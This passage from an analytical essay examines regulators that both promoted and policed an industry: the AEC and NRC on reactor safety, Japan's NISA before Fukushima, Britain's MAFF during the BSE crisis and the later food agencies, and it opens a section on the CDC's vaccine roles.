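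In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small experiments with an electrically heated core only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break, then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The results cast doubt on the calculations engineers had used to show that emergency cooling systems would work, though they didn't show that real systems would fail, because the equipment differed from a real reactor in many ways.

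The AEC set up a task force and, while waiting for its findings, tried to keep the test results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. At the time, utilities wanted faster licences, opponents were contesting several plants, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for a new breeder programme. Before the task force had finished, the AEC issued interim rules for cooling systems, and its director of regulation told reporters he was "confident" that the systems would work adequately. The regulatory staff had taken the tests seriously, and the new rules forced some plants to run at lower power. But Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC's haste supported its critics' charge that it was neglecting safety to promote nuclear power.

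Public hearings on the rules began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC had hoped to settle the technical questions, but the hearings exposed disagreement among its own experts. Morris Rosen, a senior adviser on the regulatory staff, argued that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance confidently enough to license reactors on that basis. Philip Rittenhouse, a fuel specialist at the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, also had doubts and named colleagues who shared them. Opponents accused the AEC of trying to silence a staff witness who disagreed with its position. The final rule made modest changes, such as lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

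These witnesses were credible in the same way as a promoter who gives a warning, because they criticised the policy of the body they worked for. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory that the AEC paid for, had also had this credibility in 1969. They claimed that if every American received the permitted dose of radiation, there would be 17,000 extra cancer cases a year, and they later raised the figure to 32,000. But most radiation specialists thought the AEC was right. The permitted dose applied at the fence of a nuclear plant, so the whole population could not receive it, and in 1968 most plants had released less than 3% of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1% of that allowed in gases.

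In 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the permitted releases about a hundredfold anyway. Many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits. A student who had heard Victor Bond, a radiation expert from Brookhaven, debate one of the AEC's opponents said, "Dr. Bond sounds good, but we can't believe him. He works for the government." The AEC's conduct was not the only reason for this distrust, because the Vietnam War had damaged trust in government generally. Even so, the AEC had lost credibility on a subject where it was probably trustworthy.

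James Schlesinger, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), tried to repair its reputation without changing its legal duties. In October 1971 he told industry leaders not to expect the AEC to fight their political battles, and described it as a referee. Some environmentalists welcomed the speech, but the disputes continued. In 1974 Congress replaced the AEC with the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the promotional work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversaw safety. Critics had compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but President Nixon wanted a separate agency in order to license plants faster during the energy crisis.

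### The Rasmussen study

The NRC opened in January 1975 and inherited a study that the AEC had begun as its answer to WASH-740. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led about 60 experts who tried to calculate how likely a serious accident was. They used fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the failures of individual parts. If a pump and its spare each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a fire or a maintenance mistake also disables both once in 1,000 attempts, the total chance of losing both is about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Shared causes are easy to overlook and hard to measure, so they were one of the main weaknesses of such calculations.

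AEC leaders had expected good news from Rasmussen's study, and the general manager thought it would "bury" WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, was reluctant to let Rasmussen estimate deaths and said of the study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He agreed in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate that the chance of a meltdown with serious health effects was about one in a million. A section Ramey had added, comparing nuclear power with everyday risks such as flying, grew into the executive summary.

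After detailed work, the team estimated a much higher overall chance of an accident, one in 17,000 per year of reactor operation. The most likely causes were small leaks and human errors rather than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. The estimates in the table are for somewhat different kinds of accident, but they show how far apart the experts were and which figures reached the public.

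| Estimate | Yearly chance per reactor | What the AEC did |
|---|---|---|
| Experts consulted for WASH-740, 1957 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 billion | Published it |
| Contractor's estimate from operating records, 1964–65 | Up to 1 in 500 | Withheld it until 1973 |
| Estimate from failure data and judgement, 1964–65 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion | Withheld it until 1973 |
| Rasmussen's rough estimate, May 1973 | 1 in 1 million | Approved the full study |
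| Rasmussen's draft study, August 1974 | 1 in 17,000 | Published it |

The AEC deserves credit for publishing a draft whose findings were much worse than it had expected. But its chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker. Poker odds are exact, so the comparison made Rasmussen's estimates sound more precise than they were.

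In October 1975 the NRC published the final version of the study. Unlike its predecessor, the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, yet its chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". Its press release put the chance that a reactor accident would fatally injure someone living near a plant at one in five billion a year. Morris Udall, who chaired a committee of the House of Representatives, complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty and asked for a new summary by independent authors. The NRC instead appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California.

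The reviewers praised the methods and thought regulators should use them more. But they found that the study greatly understated its margins of error, and they couldn't tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. They called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". Harold Lewis told the commissioners that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should not have been attached to the study.

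In a policy statement on 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said that it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable. Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer and not the physicist, mailed the statement to licensing judges. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979), the commission's secretary, instructed staff to distribute the study from then on only with the review and the policy statement. A few days later, the presenter of *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, said more bluntly that the government had admitted that some of the reassurance it had been "peddling" was unfounded.

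The split did not stop a government agency from overselling nuclear safety. The AEC had set the study's purpose, and the NRC, which had new legal duties, inherited the study along with much of the AEC's staff and outlook. A safety agency may also want people to believe that the plants it licenses are safe, because unsafe plants would reflect badly on its work. The split still made some difference. The AEC had withheld its 1965 figures for eight years, while the NRC publicly disowned the study's summary after a little over three, though a congressman had to start the process.

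Ten weeks after the withdrawal, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and about half of the core melted. In the body of the study, Rasmussen's team had warned of exactly these problems, small leaks and human error. The containment held and little radioactivity escaped. But the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and newspapers repeated the warning in headlines before the NRC established that there was too little oxygen for an explosion. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. Contradictory statements from officials and the company damaged the NRC's credibility, although it had erred on the side of warning. The NRC had also missed similar malfunctions at other plants because nobody had put the information together, and changing how independent it was would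 not have fixed that.

### The regulator's new instructions

The NRC's duties have since moved back towards promotion. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up the building of reactors. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy. Under the statement adopted in January 2025, the commission is still to protect public health and safety, but by "enabling" the use and deployment of nuclear technology.

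In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit important new rules to the White House for review. In May he signed Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the order directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. In June the president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said there had been no cause.

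The work under this order covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September. The letter supports efficient regulation but asks whether the NRC has considered how so many changes together would affect safety and public confidence. It particularly objects to a proposal to drop the rule that plants must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and rely on fixed thresholds instead.

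In October 2026 the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule under the order, which lets companies support their applications with data from reactors that the energy and war departments have tested. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how their reactor differs from the one tested, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Licensing*. In November the NRC announced a narrower role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose warning about the Detroit reactor the AEC had tried to keep confidential. The committee will concentrate on new designs and other important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman supports the change, and there is a good case for not using scarce experts to review familiar designs. But whoever decides which issues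 are important enough for the committee could dismiss a serious one, just as a small leak seemed unimportant before the accident at Three Mile Island.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that "independence does not mean isolation" and that rapidly growing demand for power requires quicker decisions on reactors (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). Congress is considering six bills on matters including the NRC's staffing, independent technical review and transparency. In *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, Finan (2026) expects the bills' success to depend on whether the NRC can work faster while preserving safety oversight and public confidence.

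The NRC does not finance or design reactors, so none of this restores the 1954 mandate. But it now works towards a national target for nuclear capacity, under a president who has shown he will remove commissioners. An NRC approval is therefore weaker evidence of safety than before 2024, even if its engineers are just as careful, and a refusal would be stronger evidence of danger.

### Japan's safety myth

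Japan created its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001 and placed it inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which was responsible for the energy supply and promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to check NISA's work, but it had few staff and little power.

The AEC had never promised that accidents were impossible, but Japanese officials and power companies came much closer to doing so, especially when they sought the consent of towns near planned reactors. The Japanese call the resulting belief the "safety myth". It made later improvements difficult, because an operator that proposed a higher sea wall would be admitting that the existing one might be too low. Residents would ask why officials had called the plant safe, opponents could use the admission in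 court, and the plant might have to close during the work. Each new assurance made a later warning harder to issue, until officials had reason to avoid looking for dangers they would then have to disclose.

In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission considered enlarging the emergency zones around plants to match international guidelines. NISA resisted, arguing that the change would make the public anxious. In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami of 15.7 metres could strike its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which stood about 10 metres above the sea. The company built no new defences and did not tell NISA about the figure until 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant and led to meltdowns in three reactors.

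NISA had also helped create an appearance of support from ordinary residents. Its officials asked power companies to bring sympathetic audience members and arrange favourable questions for government-sponsored meetings in 2006 and 2007 about using plutonium fuel in reactors. Chubu Electric, which disclosed one of these requests in July 2011, said it had encouraged people to attend but refused to plant questions. A panel appointed by METI later confirmed that officials had interfered in several meetings.

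On 12 March, during the accident, a NISA spokesman said that the fuel might be melting. The agency soon replaced him, and its later spokesmen were more guarded. TEPCO did not acknowledge the meltdowns until May. NISA first rated the accident 3 on the international scale of nuclear accidents. It raised the rating to 4 later on 12 March, after an explosion at one of the reactors. It then raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the maximum, on 12 April.

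The government also had a computer system, SPEEDI, for forecasting where the wind would carry radiation. It produced forecasts from the first day, but officials published none until 23 March. Before then, some residents of the town of Namie fled north-west to a district in the path of the radiation. Officials said the forecasts rested on assumed amounts of radioactivity because they had no measurements of how much was escaping. One of the prime minister's advisers later said that they had feared a panic. The two main inquiries disagreed about whether the forecasts would have helped. Parliament's investigators thought them too uncertain to guide the first evacuations, while a committee appointed by the government thought they could have helped people choose a direction. Forecasts based on assumed amounts are a poor guide to doses, but they can still show which way the wind is carrying the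 radiation. The education ministry ran the system, so the delay was a failure of the government as a whole and not only of NISA.

In July 2012 the parliamentary inquiry, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that TEPCO had in effect captured its regulators, who lacked expertise and gave in to its wish to avoid new requirements. That September the government replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry, and restricted the new agency's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

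In the annual survey by the public relations firm Edelman, the share of university-educated Japanese who trusted the government fell from 51% shortly before the accident to 25% in the autumn after it. Trust in energy companies fell from 75% to 29%. These figures cover the government and the energy industry as a whole, in a year that also saw a catastrophic earthquake and a change of prime minister, so they can't isolate the effect of NISA's conduct. They also don't show whether the new authority won back trust. But in November 2024 the authority took a step that a body serving the industry would be reluctant to take, refusing for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga plant.

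### The case for the dual mandate

Devanney, an advocate of cheap nuclear power, thinks all these reforms were mistakes. The AEC's plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever generated and harmed no member of the public. France built most of its reactors while its safety service sat inside the industry ministry. Japan built about 60 reactors in an average of under four years each. Devanney argues that someone has to weigh a reactor's danger against the benefits of its power and the harm from the coal it replaces, and that a regulator responsible only for safety will never do so, because it loses nothing by refusing. Devanney recalls an Indonesian nuclear regulator who openly said that the problems of coal were not his concern.

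The argument about incentives is good, and too much caution can do great harm. Radiation from the Fukushima accident killed very few people, if any. After the accident, Japan shut down its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised the price of electricity. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people used less heating as a result, and that at least 1,280 died from cold between 2011 and 2014.

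The history of costs supports Devanney's account less well. General Electric and Westinghouse sold several AEC-era plants at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them, so their shareholders paid for part of the cheap electricity. The average time to approve construction also rose from about one year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, when the AEC still had both duties. Its regulatory staff had grown by about 50% while their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%. American utilities ordered no new plants for years after 1978, which fits Devanney's account of a safety-only regulator, but the Three Mile Island accident happened a few months later and would have discouraged buyers under any regulator.

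France is better evidence for the dual mandate. It built many reactors under a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and no accident there harmed the public. But a good safety record doesn't prove that officials were frank about the risks. Japan's record also looked good until March 2011, and by then TEPCO had known for almost three years that a tsunami might overwhelm the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

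The deaths from cold during the shutdown that followed show how much a country can lose by giving up nuclear power, as Devanney argues. But Japan kept its reactors closed for so long partly because people no longer believed the officials who called them safe, and those officials had worked under the arrangement Devanney recommends.

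## British beef and BSE: a farm ministry that also spoke for food safety

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) had a dual mandate over food much like the AEC's over reactors. It looked after the economic interests of farmers and food companies, and also had to protect the public from dangers in food. In 1986 its vets identified BSE, a new disease in cattle, and for the next ten years the ministry had to tell the public whether beef was safe.

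Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", slowly destroys the brains of cattle. The cause is a prion, a misfolded protein that survives ordinary cooking. Cattle caught the disease from feed containing the rendered remains of other animals. People who eat infected tissue can develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), an incurable illness that killed mostly young people, usually within about a year of the first symptoms. *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom* (Cleeland, 2018) puts the toll at 170,000 infected cattle, 4.4 million more killed as a precaution and 164 human deaths in Britain. The number of deaths has since reached 178.

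### What the ministry knew, 1986–1989

MAFF's scientists suspected that BSE was scrapie, a similar sheep disease, in cattle. Britons had eaten sheep with scrapie for generations without apparent harm, so on this theory beef was probably safe too. But experiments had already shown that once a strain of scrapie had jumped to a new species, nobody could predict which other species it would infect. Early in 1988 a senior official in the ministry's animal health group told colleagues that there was no evidence of danger to people, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

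The ministry told outsiders very little at first. From December 1986 it bound its laboratory scientists to strict confidentiality, according to van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, which draws heavily on documents from the later public inquiry. The chief veterinary officer warned the minister that publicity might lead to "hysterical demands" for drastic measures and cause other countries to reject British cattle. Officials also decided against requiring farmers to report cases, partly because the public might infer that the ministry knew of a danger in meat or milk. The government's chief medical officer did not hear of BSE until March 1988, 17 months after the ministry did. The ministry consulted him then only because its ministers wanted his support for leaving visibly sick cattle in the human food supply.

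By then senior MAFF officials had changed their minds about those cattle. In February 1988 they recommended destroying them and compensating the farmers, arguing privately that the government would be blamed if BSE infected people. The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, refused. His private secretary explained that the minister wanted to know where the money would come from, had publicly rejected a similar argument from sugar beet growers, and thought the measure would make the export position worse. The measure would have been cheap, since about 1,200 sick animals had been recorded by mid-1988 and van Zwanenberg and Millstone put the cost of compensation at roughly £1.5 million. It would not have prevented the epidemic, because contaminated feed had already infected many more cattle that still looked healthy.

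At the chief medical officer's insistence, the government then set up a small working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. At its first meeting, on 20 June 1988, the working party told the government to remove sick cattle from the food supply. On the same day, MAFF announced a ban on feeding cattle and sheep with protein made from either species. Pigs and poultry could still eat it, because they were the rendering industry's main market. For the next six years or so, pig and poultry feed contaminated cattle feed, which greatly prolonged the epidemic.

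Southwood's report, published in February 1989, concluded that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. It added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. Ministers quoted the first statement for years, usually without the second.

The report did not recommend keeping the brains of apparently healthy cattle out of food, although infected animals carry the agent long before they fall ill. Southwood said in 1996 that the working party had considered such a ban "a no-goer", because MAFF already found its proposals "pretty revolutionary". The scientists had therefore adjusted their advice to what they thought the ministry would accept, and the ministry then presented that advice to the public as science. *BSE in the UK*, a paper on why the government's risk communication failed, traces much of the later trouble to this report, which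 did not explain how it had treated uncertainty. Readers could not easily tell whether the risk was remote even without the precautions or only if everyone followed them.

MAFF banned brains, spinal cords and some other offal from human food in November 1989. Pet-food and meat companies had already told the ministry they would voluntarily stop using cattle offal, and ministers did not want to be seen acting after them. Between the working party's first meeting and the ban, Britons ate an estimated 30,000 infected cattle that were at least halfway through the disease's incubation period.

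### "Perfectly safe"

In May 1990 vets reported that a Siamese cat in Bristol had died of a disease like BSE. Cats do not catch scrapie, so the case was evidence that BSE could infect animals that scrapie could not. That month John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor, gave his four-year-old daughter Cordelia a hamburger in front of the press. Ansell and Vogel's *The Contested Governance of European Food Safety* opens its account of the crisis with this scene.

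Gummer's feeding his child a hamburger was stronger evidence of his sincerity than words alone, since few fathers would feed their child something they thought dangerous. It could reassure people who suspected him of reporting bias, but it couldn't rule out a danger he didn't know about. He knew no more than his scientists about whether BSE could infect people, and they were uncertain.

In the same month the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), the government's standing panel of experts on such diseases, advised the government that it would not be justified in stating categorically that there was no risk to humans. On 7 June Gummer assured members of Parliament that British beef was "perfectly safe" and that the scientific evidence for this was clear. In a draft paper that year, SEAC also pointed out that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee about British beef. Health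 and agriculture officials suggested changes, and the MAFF official who sent the paper on to ministers reported that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" were gone.

These assurances made further precautions harder to take. The controls of 1988 and 1989 reduced people's exposure but did not end it, as the ministry's experts had said. Once ministers had called beef safe, people would ask why it needed any new control. At a MAFF meeting in September 1989, those present discussed mechanically recovered meat, the scraps that machines strip from bones, which could contain infectious nerve tissue. They recognised the danger but agreed not to raise it, for fear of having to concede other dangers. A few months later, environmental health officers asked for a rule that slaughterhouses should cut the meat from a cow's head before opening the skull. The rule would have cost little.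 Ministers had qualms about the existing practice, but officials persuaded them that a new rule would lead to demands about spinal cords, then about nerves and lymph nodes, which nobody could remove from a carcass.

In *Mad Cow Disease*, Millstone and Van Zwanenberg (2007) call this painting policy-making into a corner. Japanese nuclear officials later faced the same problem over sea walls.

The reassurance was meant to protect beef sales, but it made beef more dangerous because it also reached the people who were supposed to carry out the controls. MAFF had said that science did not strictly require the offal ban, so slaughterhouse staff had little reason to take the ban more seriously than the ministry appeared to. When inspectors made unannounced visits in 1995, 48% of slaughterhouses were breaking the rules.

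On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in unusually young patients. SEAC thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban. A week later the European Union banned exports of British beef, a trade worth about £700 million a year. The total value of the British beef market fell by an estimated 36% over the following twelve months.

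### What the Phillips Inquiry concluded

A new Labour government set up a public inquiry in January 1998 under Lord Phillips, a senior judge. It took evidence from more than 600 witnesses and reported in 16 volumes in October 2000. On whether the government had lied, the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) was milder than many expected: "The Government did not lie to the public about BSE." Ministers and officials had believed the risk to humans was remote. The inquiry concluded that most of those who dealt with the disease before March 1996 deserved credit.

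Phillips did criticise the secrecy of the first six months. According to The Independent, he told reporters that there was no concealment after that, but there was "a failure to give the public a balanced picture about risk". Anyone who followed the research could see the evidence against the scrapie theory, but the BSE Inquiry found that the government never announced that this evidence meant transmission to humans was more likely. The government considered beef safe provided that slaughterhouses removed the dangerous parts. Some official statements left out that condition, and people took them to mean that BSE could not infect them at all.

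The inquiry attributed all this to fear of public alarm. The government was "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction" and took an approach to information "whose object was sedation". Phillips called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and held it largely responsible for the public's sense of betrayal in 1996. But the inquiry did not blame MAFF's dual mandate, and found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers.

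If that is right, moving food safety out of the farm ministry would not have solved the problem, because health officials can also fear a panic. Some evidence supports this. In May 1990 the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, who had no duty to promote beef, also said publicly that everyone could eat it safely. Dorrell was health secretary when he said in December 1995 that there was no conceivable risk.

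### The harsher reading

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find it hard to reconcile the inquiry's verdict on MAFF with its own evidence. They argue that the ministry covertly put concerns about sales and public spending before health, and that this affected the science as well as the public statements. One official told the inquiry that the government depended on outside committees for credibility, so the key was "setting up the Committee, who is on it, and the nature of their investigations". MAFF excluded the Public Health Laboratory Service, Britain's established body for tracking new human diseases, because, according to the chief medical officer for Wales, involving it would have looked like admitting a possible risk to humans.

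The ministry's choice of research had a similar effect. A random survey of slaughtered cattle would have helped to show how many infected animals people were eating. The laboratories had the capacity and it would have been fairly cheap, but the first such survey came in 1999 and covered only cattle already barred from human food. An experiment on whether feeding cattle scrapie-infected material gave them BSE did not begin until 1996, although it bore directly on the government's main argument for safety. MAFF was also reluctant to give infected brains to leading American researchers. As in Pei's model, a source can leave its audience badly informed just by choosing which tests to run.

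Millstone and van Zwanenberg (2005) trace the bias further back, to MAFF's development into a producer-oriented institution. Their case is strongest for 1987 and 1988, when officials and ministers recorded their worries about exports. It is weaker for the 1990s, since a scientist who sincerely thought BSE was harmless would also have seen little urgency in doing the missing experiments. The two explanations are difficult to separate in any case, because the over-reaction officials feared was largely people refusing to buy beef.

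Acheson's reassurance also supports Phillips's position less than it first appears to, because the health officials' agreement was not independent. They became involved 17 months late and depended on MAFF for most of what they knew about the cattle.

Phillips's finding that ministers did not lie is convincing, since they probably did believe that beef was safe. But Gummer's statement to Parliament was about the evidence, and SEAC had told the government that the evidence could not support such certainty. Gummer could have sincerely believed that beef was safe and still overstated how strong the evidence was.

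The death toll so far makes this failure look even more unnecessary. In 1999 the neurologist John Collinge thought up to a million cases were possible, but 178 people have died. In a population of about 58 million, that is a risk of roughly one in 330,000 per person, although more cases may appear because the disease can take decades to develop. "Remote" was a defensible word for the individual risk. If ministers had said in 1990 that the danger was probably very small but could not be ruled out, and that the controls reduced it without removing it, they would have had nothing to retract in 1996.

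### The Food Standards Agency

Labour had promised an independent food agency before it won the 1997 election, and Parliament passed the law creating it a year before the Phillips inquiry reported. Parliament therefore acted on the theory that the ministry's dual mandate was to blame, which the inquiry later declined to endorse.

The *Food Standards Act 1999* created the Food Standards Agency (FSA), which opened in April 2000 and took over functions from the agriculture minister. Its main objective is to protect public health from risks in food and to protect consumers' other interests in food. The act gives it no duty to help farmers or food companies sell their products. Access to Law's *Food Standards Agency* entry uses the FSA as an example of a "non-ministerial" department, one without a minister at its head. The FSA answers to Parliament through health ministers, so the minister responsible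 for farming cannot give it orders. A chairman, a deputy and eight to twelve other members run it. The governments in Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland appoint some of these members, and whoever appoints a member must first consider whether the person has financial or other interests that could prejudice the work.

Section 19 of the *Food Standards Act 1999* deals most directly with what went wrong over BSE. It lets the FSA publish its advice to ministers, the results of its monitoring and any other information it holds, "in such manner as it thinks fit". The agency has to respect data protection law and a few other legal limits, and to weigh the public interest against confidentiality, but no other ban on publication applies. The official notes to the Act call this power important to the agency's influence and independence, since ministers do not have to accept its advice. When the FSA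 publishes that advice, readers can compare it with the minister's decision. With this power, SEAC could have published the sentences that officials removed from its 1990 draft.

The power is only a permission, however, so an agency that wished to keep quiet could choose not to use it. The FSA tried to make openness a habit. Its board meets and takes decisions in public, and when the Phillips report appeared, the agency promised that "never again will vital information on food safety risks be withheld", according to the trade publication Just Food. It soon had to apply that promise to sheep, which scientists thought might have caught BSE from the same feed as cattle, though nobody had found a case on a farm. The agency told the public about this possibility, called it theoretical, and did not advise anyone to stop eating lamb. MAFF had thought it too dangerous to make that kind of statement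 about beef.

Devanney objects that safety-only regulators lose nothing by refusing. This applies less to the FSA than to a nuclear regulator, because the 1999 act requires the FSA to consider the likely costs and benefits of using its powers, as well as the size of a risk and the uncertainty about it. MAFF itself was too cautious after the crisis, when the reputation it had lost by denying a risk gave it a reason to act on even a tiny one. In December 1997 SEAC estimated a 5% chance that beef sold on the bone would cause a single case of vCJD in the following year. SEAC set out several options, which was better practice than Southwood's silent compromise, and the agriculture minister chose a ban. Many people found the ban absurd, and it lasted two years.

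### The European reform

The European Commission, which proposes and administers EU law, had a similar conflict of duties. Until the crisis, responsibility for handling BSE lay mainly with its departments for agriculture and for industry and the internal market. Britain banned contaminated feed for its own cattle in June 1988 but kept selling it abroad, and its exports of meat and bone meal to the rest of the Community rose from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 in 1989. In 1989 the Commission asked Britain to stop these exports, but Britain refused. The Commission did not require all member states to ban such feed for cattle until 1994. The Foundation for Science and Technology (2001) reported the view, expressed at a meeting, that this trade had caused real anger in France and that Britain should have given clearer warnings even though it had broken no rule.

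In 1997 the Commission moved its scientific committees to the department for consumers and health. In 2002 the EU founded the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) under a regulation that separates risk assessment from risk management. EFSA's scientists assess a risk and publish their opinion, including any minority view. The Commission and the member states then decide what to do, and may also consider costs, traditions and other factors. EFSA may speak to the public about risks on its own initiative, but it cannot ban a food.

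Britain and the EU had therefore divided responsibilities differently. The FSA separates food safety from the promotion of farming, but it both estimates risks and helps decide what to do about them. EFSA addresses Southwood's compromise more directly because its panels have no say over policy, which gives them less reason to consider what a ministry would accept. They also don't need to consider it, because someone else must openly take responsibility for judging a precaution too expensive.

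Separation from a farm ministry does not protect a food safety agency from influence through its experts. EFSA still depends on outside experts, many of whom have worked with food companies. In 2012 the chair of its management board resigned to join an institute funded by the food industry, and the EU's Court of Auditors found that EFSA was not managing conflicts of interest adequately.

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone also cite comparative research from the 1990s, which found that countries that combined sponsoring industry with protecting consumers, such as Ireland, took fewer precautions over BSE than countries that separated the two roles, such as Austria. This fits their argument, but Ireland also had a far larger beef export trade to lose and might have been less cautious under any arrangement.

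### Did trust follow?

In *What Determines Trust in Information About Food-Related Risks?* (1996), Lynn Frewer and colleagues interviewed people about how they told good sources from bad ones, then put their descriptions to a larger sample in a questionnaire. People trusted sources they considered accurate, knowledgeable and concerned for public welfare. They distrusted sources they thought distorted information or had been wrong before. Neither expertise alone nor complete freedom to speak was enough to earn trust. People placed more trust in moderately accountable sources, which favours an agency that can publish what it likes but has to answer to Parliament.

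The study measured impressions of sources, not the effect of reforming a source, and a new agency needs time to build a good record. A year after the FSA opened, the Foundation for Science and Technology reported a similar caution from social scientists that openness was necessary but not sufficient for trust.

Later surveys were fairly encouraging. Unni Kjærnes, Mark Harvey and Alan Warde surveyed six European countries in 2002 for their book *Trust in Food* (2007). They found the British among the most confident that their food was safe, only six years after the BSE announcement. In the EU's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 64% of people said they were confident in what national food agencies and EFSA told them about food risks, while 47% said the same of national governments. That 17-point gap is the best evidence here that separation helps, because the same people answered both questions in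 the same survey. In 2019, when the question was worded differently, 60% trusted national authorities on food risks and 58% trusted EU institutions, while 82% trusted scientists.

In the FSA's regular survey, *Food and You 2*, a little over three quarters of people who knew something about the agency trusted it in 2020 to make sure that food was safe and as described. By 2023 about seven in ten did. Trust in British government generally also fell in those years, so the drop may have little to do with food. None of these series covers the same question both before and after 1996, so they cannot show how much trust the reform restored.

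Other things were improving at the same time. BSE cases peaked at about 37,000 in 1992 and then fell steadily, mainly because of MAFF's 1988 feed ban. By the time the FSA opened, British households were eating nearly as much beef as before the crisis. People may have felt safer because they stopped seeing sick cattle on television, and it is easy for an agency to seem honest when it has nothing terrible to announce. Trust in officials was also rising outside food. The polling firm Ipsos found that 25% of Britons trusted civil servants to tell the truth in 1983 and about 60% did by the late 2010s, while trust in government ministers remained very low.

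The FSA's independence was perhaps easier to reduce than its founders had hoped. The agency had clashed with large food companies over "traffic light" labels, which mark foods red, amber or green for fat, sugar and salt. In July 2010, ten weeks after taking office, a new coalition government announced that it would move nutrition policy in England to the Department of Health and some labelling policy to the farm ministry's successor. Ministers said this would bring public health work together. The move also put advice on diet back under a minister while the government was seeking voluntary agreements with the food industry. The agency kept responsibility for food safety and its power to publish.

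The new division of responsibility was tested in January 2013, when Irish inspectors found horsemeat in beef products on sale in British supermarkets. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, concluded that the 2010 changes had left businesses and local inspectors confused about which department was responsible.

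## Vaccines: recommending a product and reporting its harms

Britain took food safety away from the ministry that promoted farming, but the United States has never separated the same roles for vaccines. Its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends vaccines, buys them for about half of the country's children and encourages parents to accept them. It also monitors the injuries they cause and reports them to the public. For decades, critics said the CDC was too attached to vaccines to be frank about their harms. Since 2025 it has faced the opposite suspicion, because it answers to a health secretary who used to campaign against vaccines and it has begun to warn of dangers that the evidence does not support.

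### Why health agencies do both

A health agency promotes a vaccine to prevent illness and looks for side effects for the same reason, so its two roles conflict less than those of MAFF, which promoted beef for the sake of farmers' incomes. The agency's roles also depend on each other. A vaccine that seriously injures one person in 100,000 is well worth having during an epidemic that seriously harms one in 1,000, but not after the disease has disappeared. Officials need both rates to judge this, and they get them from the same doctors, hospitals and vaccination records.

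Some conflict remains because an immunisation manager is accountable for the childhood vaccination rate, which a frightening report can lower. Vaccinating one child also helps to protect others, so an official may sincerely believe that a true statement about a rare side effect will lead to deaths if it keeps enough families away. That is a better motive for silence than protecting beef exports, so the silence may be easier to excuse.

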